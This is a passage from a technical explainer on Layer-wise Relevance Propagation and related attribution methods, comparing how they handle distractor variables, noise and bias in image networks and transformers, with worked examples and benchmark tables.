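In the example, y equals s. If signal and distractor are independent, the covariance of x1 with y is the variance of s and that of x2 with y is zero, so a = (1, 0). The method then runs backward through the network with each weight multiplied by the matching entry of a, which here gives (1 · 1, −1 · 0) = (1, 0), whatever the value of d. A companion method, PatternNet, passes back a itself, so it displays the estimated signal rather than the signal's contribution to the output.

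PatternAttribution is also a version of Deep Taylor Decomposition. Its root point is the input minus the estimated signal. In both cases this is the distractor, (3, 3) in the first and (−2, −2) in the second. Deep Taylor Decomposition left the choice of root point open, and PatternAttribution gives a reason for choosing one, but it needs the training data. For neurons with a ReLU, Kindermans and colleagues estimate separate patterns for inputs that switch the neuron on and inputs that don't, because the weights only have to remove distractors while the neuron is on.

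Kindermans and colleagues tested this on VGG16 with ImageNet photographs. In the first test, they subtracted the estimated signal from a neuron's input and checked how well a linear predictor could still recover the neuron's output from the remainder. A good estimate should leave little to recover. Using the weights as the estimate helped somewhat in the first layer but overall did little better than a random direction. The learned patterns did far better throughout. This suggests that much of the weight in trained image networks serves to cancel distractors. The test is less informative about LRP-0, which treats the whole input as signal and so leaves no remainder to test. The learned patterns also had an advantage, because Kindermans and colleagues derived them by optimising this same measure, though they scored them on new images.

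The second test, a deletion test, replaced up to 100 patches of 9 × 9 pixels with each patch's average colour, starting with the highest-scoring patch. PatternAttribution made the predicted probability fall fastest by a large margin. LRP-0 came next, slightly ahead of the w² rule. A simpler version of the learned patterns, which ignores the ReLU, did worse than both, even though it had done well in the convolutional layers in the first test.

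Deletion is an odd way to check whether a map ignores distractors. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, analyse a two-input problem in which the noise in the inputs is only partly correlated. If c is the correlation, and σ1 and σ2 are the standard deviations of the noise, the best weights are proportional to

(1, −c · σ1 / σ2)

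With c = 0.8 and variances of 0.8 and 0.5, this is (1, −1.01), so the uninformative input gets a slightly larger weight in absolute value. By their formulas, deleting an input by setting its weight to zero increases the squared error by about 1.02 for the informative input and 0.25 for the other. A deletion test would therefore give a lower score to a map that correctly leaves out the distractor, so PatternAttribution's better result on photographs can't have come only from leaving out distractors.

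Wilming and colleagues found that the methods that gave the uninformative input exactly zero all used statistics of the training data. LRP uses such statistics only in the form of PatternAttribution. Haufe and colleagues summarise the case against ordinary LRP by writing that its scores reduce to the weights in a linear model. Kindermans and colleagues actually derived weight times input, and only for LRP-0. The case against LRP still holds under their result, because the uninformative input, x2, gets a score whenever it isn't zero.

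### Images with built-in distractors

In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021) extended the two-input example to images. They generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images, each 8 × 8 pixels. The signal occupied the upper left and lower left corners, and the distractor occupied the upper left and upper right. Correlated noise covered the whole image. A linear classifier learned to tell the two classes apart, almost perfectly at the highest signal strength. Because the signal was only on the left, any score in the right half of a map is a false positive.

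They tested LRP-0 and LRP-β with β = 1, and described the performance of both as moderate. In the example maps, both rules gave much more relevance to the upper right corner than to the lower left, where the signal was free of the distractor. PatternNet and PatternAttribution separated the signal from the distractor almost perfectly at high signal strength.

On single images, the plain gradient came second to these two methods and ahead of LRP, which counts against the claim that LRP reduces noise. This is probably because the gradient of a linear model is the same for every image, while LRP also depends on noisy pixel values. Averaging signed LRP-0 maps would remove some of the error. In the two-input example with s = 1, the average is (1, 0) if the distractor averages to zero. Wilming and colleagues averaged absolute values, which can't cancel, and someone explaining one decision has only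 one map to work with.

The good maps from PatternNet and PatternAttribution also have a weakness. Wilming and colleagues noticed that the map for a single image looked almost the same as the map for the whole dataset, and barely resembled the image it was meant to explain. This does no harm when the signal is always in the same place.

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, moved to harder problems. Each dataset has 40,000 images of 64 × 64 pixels showing shapes of four blocks, as in the game Tetris, on a noisy background. In the linear problem, a T in one corner means one class and an L in the opposite corner means the other. Three further problems need a non-linear model:

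- The shape changes the background by multiplication instead of addition.
- The shape moves and rotates from image to image.
- Both shapes are present, each either lighter or darker than the background, and the class depends on whether they match (the XOR problem).

Smoothing the background noise creates suppressors, because a pixel next to the shape then contains information about the noise underneath the shape. Clark and colleagues tested sixteen methods on up to three kinds of model. They ran LRP with the Captum library's default settings, which probably means LRP-ε with a tiny ε.

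Most methods did worse on smoothed noise than on independent noise. In most settings the methods performed about equally, but their scores varied so much across problems and kinds of model that Clark and colleagues declined to name a best method. When the shapes moved, a simple edge filter that doesn't use the network beat nearly every method on smoothed backgrounds, where the shapes stood out sharply and were easy for the filter to detect. The drop in scores from independent to smoothed noise was also clearest in that problem, but fainter shapes may explain part of it, since the shapes had a weight of 0.575 in the independent-noise dataset and 0.375 in the smoothed-noise dataset.

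PatternNet and PatternAttribution again did well on the linear problem but lost much of their advantage on most of the others, especially when the shapes moved. They did best on the XOR problem. Clark and colleagues point out that both methods tend to learn the complete pattern of shapes, and the XOR problem always has both shapes in the same places.

*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) introduces PatternLocal, a newer method meant to keep the idea without the fixed positions. PatternLocal first fits a linear approximation to the model around one image, then converts the approximation's weights into a pattern using the covariance among similar training images. In the paper's example, the three inputs are s1 + d, s2 − d and d, and the class is the sign of s1 · s2. The gradient generally gives the third input a nonzero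 score, while PatternLocal gives it zero.

That calculation uses the covariances of the full dataset. In a very small neighbourhood, the inputs vary almost independently and the pattern reduces to the gradient, so the neighbourhood must be wide enough to include the distractor's correlations.

On the XAI-TRIS images, PatternLocal clearly beat the other methods on the XOR and moving-shape problems, except for moving shapes on smoothed noise, where edge filters matched or beat it. Gjølbye and colleagues tuned every method against the known answers on a separate set of images. This treats the methods equally but isn't possible with real photographs. They did not test LRP, so there is still no evidence on how a tuned LRP-γ or a composite of rules would perform.

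### "But the model does use it"

Defenders of LRP can reply that a faithful map should mark x2 because the model uses it. Setting x2 to zero in the case (4, 3) changes the output from 1 to 4. A hospital with errors in its age records would get wrong predictions, and a map that gave age a score of zero would hide this risk. The map (4, −3) correctly describes the model's arithmetic, while (1, 0) omits x2's contribution.

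Haufe and colleagues answer that "using" an input is ambiguous, because changing a number in the file is different from changing the thing it measures. If the distractor itself rises from 3 to 4, both inputs rise and the output stays at 1, because the weight on x2 makes the model insensitive to the distractor. They mention a hiring model that gives weight to a protected attribute such as sex. The model might be exploiting the attribute, or it might be removing the attribute's influence from the other inputs. A regulator can't tell which from the attribute's LRP score.

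The two sides want maps for different purposes. An engineer who needs to know which inputs could make a prediction wrong should see x2 in the map, but a researcher looking for signs of a disease should not. For the second purpose, Haufe and colleagues propose a minimum condition called the statistical association property, under which an input may receive a score only if it is statistically associated with the target. They think checking a model against expert knowledge also requires this condition, since a doctor who sees age marked as important might distrust a good model. That risk is real, though it comes partly from letting the doctor believe that a marked input must be informative.

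The condition also excludes too much when applied to single inputs, as in their definition. In the XOR problem, each class contains equally many light and dark T shapes, so no single pixel of the T is associated with the class. The condition therefore doesn't allow any of the pixels to receive a score, although the two shapes together determine the answer. Clark and colleagues still count the shapes as important because they built the classes from them. But a suppressor is also uninformative alone and informative in combination with another input. Distinguishing suppressors from shapes like these requires knowing how the data were generated, which people who run LRP on real data often don't know.

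Wilming and colleagues accept that marking influential inputs can help with debugging, and they suggest keeping only inputs that are both marked in the map and associated with the target in the data. This removes x2 and keeps x1 in the subtraction example, but in the XOR problem, testing one pixel at a time would remove every pixel.

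## What happens to noise and bias when LRP is applied to transformers?

The rules described so far divide up weighted sums whose weights stay fixed after training. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models and many image models, also compute some of their weights afresh for each input. A transformer represents each token (a word, a piece of a word or a patch of an image) as a list of numbers, and its attention layers mix these lists. From each token, an attention layer computes a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the query of token j by the key of token i to get a number z_ji, called a logit, and a function called the softmax turns the logits into positive weights that add up to 1:

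a_ji = exp(z_ji) / Σ_k exp(z_jk)

The layer's output for token j is the weighted sum of the values, o_j = Σ_i a_ji · v_i.

The ordinary LRP rules don't fit these operations. When an attention weight multiplies a value, both factors are activations rather than fixed weights. Gradient × input credits the whole product to each factor, so for 2 × 3 = 6, it gives 6 to the 2 and another 6 to the 3. The softmax acts as if it had a hidden bias term, because it gives each of N tokens a weight of 1/N even when every logit is zero.

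Transformers also use layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of its inputs and divides by their standard deviation. Doubling all the inputs leaves the output almost unchanged. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, prove that gradient × input therefore keeps only this fraction of the total relevance at each normalisation:

ε / (ε + variance)

Here ε is a tiny constant inside the normalisation, unrelated to the ε in LRP-ε. With ε = 0.00001 and a variance of 1, about one part in 100,000 of the total remains. The individual scores can still be large, since positive and negative ones nearly cancel in the total.

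### Fix the attention weights, or split the product?

Ali and colleagues treat the attention weights and the divisor in the normalisation as constants during the backward pass. Attention then becomes a weighted sum of the values, and LRP-0 applies. Later papers call this method CP-LRP, after "conservative propagation". Implementing it takes one extra instruction at each attention and normalisation step, followed by gradient × input. CP-LRP is therefore gradient × input for a substitute network whose attention weights and divisors are held constant.

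Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, want relevance to reach the attention weights as well. Their method splits the relevance of each product equally between its two factors. Half goes to the value and half to the attention weight, which passes its half back through the softmax by a first-order Taylor approximation:

R(z_i) = z_i · (R(a_i) − a_i · Σ_k R(a_k))

The softmax's hidden bias term keeps whatever is left over. Each logit then splits its relevance equally between the query and the key.

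If a layer has two tokens with logits 1.1 and 0 and values 2 and −2, the attention weights are about 0.75 and 0.25, so the output is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.

| Method | Relevance of the values | Relevance of the logits | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | (1.5, −0.5) | (0.82, 0) | 1.82 |
| CP-LRP | (1.5, −0.5) | (0, 0) | 1 |
| AttnLRP | (0.75, −0.25) | (0.41, 0) | 0.91 |

At this layer, AttnLRP equals half of gradient × input. CP-LRP conserves relevance exactly, but a token that matters only because it directs attention to other tokens receives no relevance.

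The softmax rule multiplies by the logit, which brings back the input bias inside the network. Adding 10 to both logits changes neither the attention weights nor the output, yet AttnLRP's logit scores go from (0.41, 0) to (4.16, −3.75). LRP-0 produces the same kind of large, opposite scores at a neuron whose inputs nearly cancel. LRP-ε undoes the effect at the next step toward the input if the 10 comes from a bias term in the keys and the user keeps bias terms, but the effect stays in the map if the 10 comes from the tokens.

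### What the methods claim about noise

Ali and colleagues argue mainly from conservation. On handwritten digits, the sum of the gradient × input scores was almost anticorrelated with the network's output, while the sum of the CP-LRP scores followed it closely. They also tested faithfulness by starting from an empty input and adding tokens, most relevant first. The table gives the area under the curve for the correct class's probability, where higher is better. IMDB and SST-2 contain film reviews, BACE contains molecules, and MNIST contains handwritten digits, here cut into patches.

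| Backward pass | IMDB | SST-2 | BACE | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.920 | 0.847 | 0.646 | 0.942 |
| Attention weights fixed | 0.911 | 0.855 | 0.645 | 0.942 |
| Normalisation fixed | 0.935 | 0.907 | 0.702 | 0.947 |
| Both fixed | 0.939 | 0.908 | 0.707 | 0.948 |

Ali and colleagues report consistent improvement across all nine of their datasets, which holds when the two changes are used together. On every dataset, holding the normalisation fixed helped more than holding the attention weights fixed, and on IMDB and BACE the attention rule alone did slightly worse than gradient × input. Most of CP-LRP's benefit in these tests seems to come from the normalisation rule, which is discussed less than the attention rule.

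"LRP" also refers to more than one procedure. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), the early code had no LRP rule for the activation functions between attention layers, so results from that code may not apply to versions that have such a rule.

Achtibat and colleagues cite noise in their case for AttnLRP. They attribute the noise of gradient × input to shattered gradients, and report that neither SmoothGrad nor Integrated Gradients removed it in large transformers. They also report that AttnLRP is more faithful than the alternatives on the language models LLaMa 2, Mixtral 8x7b and Flan-T5 and on vision transformers. However, they apply LRP-γ only to vision transformers, because language models "lack visible noise". For language models they use LRP-ε in every linear layer, which does little to limit cancellation.

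When relevance scores for text look free of noise, that is weak evidence that they are. Speckle is easy to see in a heatmap of a photograph because neighbouring pixels usually belong together and should have similar scores, but neighbouring words can correctly have very different scores.

So for text, the improvement has to come from the new rules for attention, normalisation and activation functions. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) shows how similar AttnLRP is to gradient saliency by computing it in one backward pass, as the input times a gradient with altered local derivatives.

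Lee and Millan Arias (2025) report newer figures for images in *Always Keep Your Promises*. They deleted patches from 1,000 images given to a vision transformer, once starting with the most relevant patches and once with the least relevant, and measured the area between the two curves, where a larger area is better.

| Method | Area between curves |
|---|---|
| Random order | −0.02 |
| Gradient × input | −0.003 |
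| Integrated Gradients | 0.10 |
| AttnLRP | 1.46 |
| DynamicLRP, their own method | 1.46 |

Gradient × input was practically no better than chance. This gap is much larger than any in the tests on convolutional networks, which supports the claim that transformers need their own LRP rules.

It is less clear which rules produced this result. For this test, Lee and Millan Arias set DynamicLRP to skip the softmax and send relevance only through the values, as CP-LRP does. They used γ = 130 in the convolution applied to the image, but only 0.001 in the linear layers, which makes LRP-γ almost the same as LRP-0 there. So a softmax rule did not contribute to their result, and limiting cancellation in the linear layers probably contributed little. The table omits SmoothGrad, the strongest gradient method in earlier comparisons.

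### Scoring the parts inside a language model

Researchers also want to know what an internal component, such as one attention layer, does for a language model's answer. They can test this directly by replacing the component's activation a with its activation a′ from another text and measuring the change in the output. That takes a separate run for every component, so a common shortcut estimates the change from the gradient:

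change ≈ (a′ − a) · ∂f/∂a

Relevance patching (RelP), which Jafari and colleagues proposed in 2025, keeps this formula but replaces the gradient with the coefficient that LRP would use.

A simplified normalisation shows why this can help. Suppose a component supplies x1, the rest of the network supplies x2, and the output is f = x1 / √(x1² + x2²). The LRP coefficient is calculated with the square root held constant, as in CP-LRP.

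| (x1, x2) | New x1 | True change | Gradient estimate | LRP estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 1) | 0 | −0.995 | −0.010 | −0.995 |
| (1, 10) | 0 | −0.0995 | −0.0985 | −0.0995 |
| (10, 1) | 5 | −0.014 | −0.005 | −0.498 |

When the component makes up most of the vector, the gradient misses nearly the whole effect of removing it, because the normalisation compensates for small changes. The plain gradient is adequate when the component is a small part of the vector. In the last row, halving a dominant component hardly changes the output, and LRP overestimates the change by a factor of about 34. In this example, LRP coefficients predict the effect of removing a component well, but they may not predict the effect of replacing it with a similar activation from another text.

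### Two ways of writing one network

Implementation invariance is the requirement that two networks computing the same function receive the same map. The gradient always meets it, since a derivative depends only on the function. You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, credit Sundararajan and colleagues (2017) with first showing that LRP can break it. The 2017 counterexample used two networks that differed only in how they arranged their ReLUs. Here is a pair of this kind:

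f = ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2))

g = ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2))

The two functions agree for every input, and both equal 1 at (3, 1). If the user assigns no relevance to the bias terms, LRP-0 gives (1.5, −0.5) for f and (2, −1) for g. The results differ because f subtracts its constant in the last neuron, where LRP-0 divides the bias term's share between both inputs, while g subtracts it in a neuron that receives only x1.

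With the bias terms kept, LRP-0 is gradient × input, so it gives (3, −1) for both networks. But keeping them doesn't make the results match under the rules that people prefer for cleaner maps. With γ = 1, for example, LRP-γ gives (1.5, −0.25) for f and (1.6, −0.33) for g.

Batch normalisation causes the same problem. Suppose a layer computes z = x1 − 2·x2, and a normalisation with a learned scale of −1 turns this into y = −z. At (1, 1), z is −1 and y is 1. The positive-only rule assigns all of y's relevance to z, then all of z's relevance to x1, its only positive contributor, so the map is (1, 0). If the two steps are merged into y = −x1 + 2·x2, the same rule gives (0, 1). The merged version gets the signs right, because x1 lowers y.

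The usual practice of merging these layers before running LRP, for which You et al. cite work from 2020 and 2021, fixes this case. The rule still isn't invariant, but merging is enough if everyone does it, because they then all explain the same version of the network.

For transformers, You et al. found a simpler failure in AttnLRP's equal split, which assigns relevance differently depending on how a product is grouped. Take 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If a network computes (2 × 3) × 4, the 4 receives 12 and the 2 and 3 receive 6 each. If it computes 2 × (3 × 4), the 2 receives 12 and the 3 and 4 receive 6 each.

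| Way of writing the product | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2 × 3) × 4 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| 2 × (3 × 4) | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Effect of setting the factor to zero | 24 | 24 | 24 |

Each multiplication halves the relevance, so a factor's score depends on how many brackets enclose it. No map that conserves relevance could reproduce the effects in the last row, because they add up to 72. But giving each factor 8 would at least have treated them alike.

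To test this in a trained model, You et al. used linear attention, a variant without the softmax. The layer's output is a product of queries, keys and values, and a program can multiply either the queries and keys or the keys and values first. They compared two networks that used different orders but had the same weights, trained on shrunken MNIST digits to 85 per cent accuracy. The two networks' AttnLRP maps had a correlation of 0.79, while their Integrated Gradients maps were identical.

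Integrated Gradients was invariant but still inaccurate. Its correlation with the effect of blanking one pixel at a time was −0.37, while AttnLRP's was 0.07 with one order of multiplication and −0.07 with the other. In this small network, neither method predicted the effect of removing a pixel, which is a bigger failing than the disagreement between the two AttnLRP maps.

Standard attention applies a softmax between the two products, so a program has to multiply queries by keys first. The test by You and colleagues therefore can't be repeated there, and they only suggest that standard attention may have the problem too. A program could still make other rearrangements, such as merging the weight matrix that usually multiplies the values with the one that multiplies the attention output. With negligible ε, LRP-0 gives the same map before and after this merge, but LRP-γ generally doesn't.

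### Leaving out one word at a time

You et al. also tested which method better predicts the effect of removing a word. Leave-one-out masks each token in turn and records the change in the model's score. This takes one run per token, so a single backward pass that gave the same answer would save computation. They used BERT, a 12-layer language model, on short film reviews from SST and long ones from IMDB.

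In the table, agreement is the average correlation with leave-one-out. The deletion score is the gap between removing the least relevant tokens first and removing the most relevant first. Higher values are better for both.

| Method | SST, agreement | SST, deletion | IMDB, agreement | IMDB, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 0.78 | 1 | 3.14 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
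| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |

On SST, CP-LRP agrees far better with leave-one-out, while AttnLRP has a slightly higher deletion score. On IMDB, CP-LRP does better on both measures, though only barely on agreement. You et al. write in their introduction that CP-LRP lags behind AttnLRP on deletion measures, but their results support this only for SST.

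Leave-one-out (first row of the table) is the reference for agreement, yet both LRP methods beat it on deletion, by a factor of two on IMDB. Redundancy probably explains part of this. If a long review praises a film five times, masking any one of the words changes little, so leave-one-out gives all of them low scores, but deleting all five would change the answer. The IMDB deletion test also removed 16 tokens at a time, which puts a method that scores tokens one at a time at a disadvantage. The agreement of 0.26 on long texts may therefore be due as much to leave-one-out's weaknesses as to LRP's.

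You et al. attribute AttnLRP's lower agreement to the softmax rule. They argue that nearly uniform attention may reflect a default rather than evidence in the text, but the rule still passes relevance through it. When the logits are large and similar, a linear approximation around them misses how much the attention would shift if a token were removed. The pair (4.16, −3.75) in the two-token example arises under these conditions.

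They tested the diagnosis by skipping the softmax in some layers and keeping AttnLRP's rule in the rest. On SST, skipping it only in layers 7 to 12 gave an agreement of 0.55, slightly better than skipping it everywhere. Skipping it in layers 3 to 12 raised the deletion score to 0.95, well above the score from using either method in every layer. They conclude that the softmax rule does the most harm in the middle and later layers.

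That conclusion fits SST better than IMDB. On IMDB, skipping the softmax in the last two layers lowered the agreement from 0.25 to 0.20, while skipping it in the first seven raised it to 0.30. The best mixture seems to depend on the data, so a user who tunes it on one dataset has little reason to trust it on another.

You et al. acknowledge that they tested only BERT and a very simple attention network, that masking a token creates unusual inputs, and that they compared few rules and gradient methods. They offer no remedy, but suggest treating a whole attention block as one unit, much as merging does for batch normalisation.

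### Words and their positions

Attention by itself ignores word order, so a transformer receives it as extra information. Many models add a list of numbers representing a word's position to the list representing the word. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) criticises LRP for transformers because it lacks positional attribution.

The conservation tests of Ali and colleagues show how the omission arises. The tests define the input as the sum of the word and position embeddings, so a token's relevance covers both. If a model always gives weight to the first token, whatever it is, the map will mark the first word, and a reader will conclude that the word mattered when only its position did.

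Other models build position into the queries and keys instead. Position then affects the output only through the logits, and CP-LRP passes no relevance to the logits. AttnLRP passes some, but it needs another rule to separate the relevance due to position from the relevance due to the word. This resembles the input bias at the pixel layer, since in both cases the score mixes what the network relied on with how the input was encoded.

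### A rule for every basic operation

AttnLRP's software needs a specially adapted copy of each model it supports. Lee and Millan Arias's DynamicLRP avoids this by working on the computation graph, the record of basic operations (additions, multiplications and so on) that deep-learning software already keeps to compute gradients. They wrote rules for 47 operations, which covered 31,440 of the 31,465 operations in 15 models for images, text and sound. The graph doesn't store every activation that LRP needs. When one is missing, the program postpones the calculation, continues through the graph to a stored activation, and rebuilds the missing one from there.

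On SQuADv2, a set of questions about short passages, the top-scoring token fell inside the model's predicted answer in 97.5 per cent of cases for RoBERTa-large and 98.6 per cent for Flan-T5-large. These figures are weaker evidence of faithfulness than they look, because the models' task is to pick out the answer in the passage, so a high score on the answer is almost guaranteed. The test doesn't check whether the map highlights the words that led the model to that answer.

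On VGG16, DynamicLRP scored 1.77 for the area between deletion curves, against 1.69 for an established LRP program and 1.50 for SmoothGrad. LRP scored higher because it ranked the unimportant pixels better. SmoothGrad was the best of the three at finding the pixels whose removal hurts most, with 2.87 against 2.72 for the established program and 2.65 for DynamicLRP.

DynamicLRP works on the graph of operations, so its map doesn't depend on how programmers group those operations into modules. An LRP program that looks up a rule for each module may treat identical arithmetic differently when it is grouped differently.

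It becomes more sensitive to the order of the arithmetic, however, because every operation now makes its own split. For an addition c = a + b, Lee and Millan Arias suggest dividing the relevance by absolute size:

R_a = R_c · |a| / (|a| + |b|)

Take the sum 3 − 2 + 1 = 2, with a relevance of 2.

| Way of writing the sum | 3 | −2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3 − 2) + 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 3 + (−2 + 1) | 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
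| LRP-0, either way | 3 | −2 | 1 |

The split keeps the scores small, which should reduce noise from cancellation. But it gives the −2 credit for a sum that the −2 lowers, and the credit for the 1 changes sixfold with the position of the brackets. Transformers contain many additions because of their skip connections. A program could avoid the problem by collecting each chain of additions into a single sum before dividing the relevance, which applies the batch-normalisation repair to addition.
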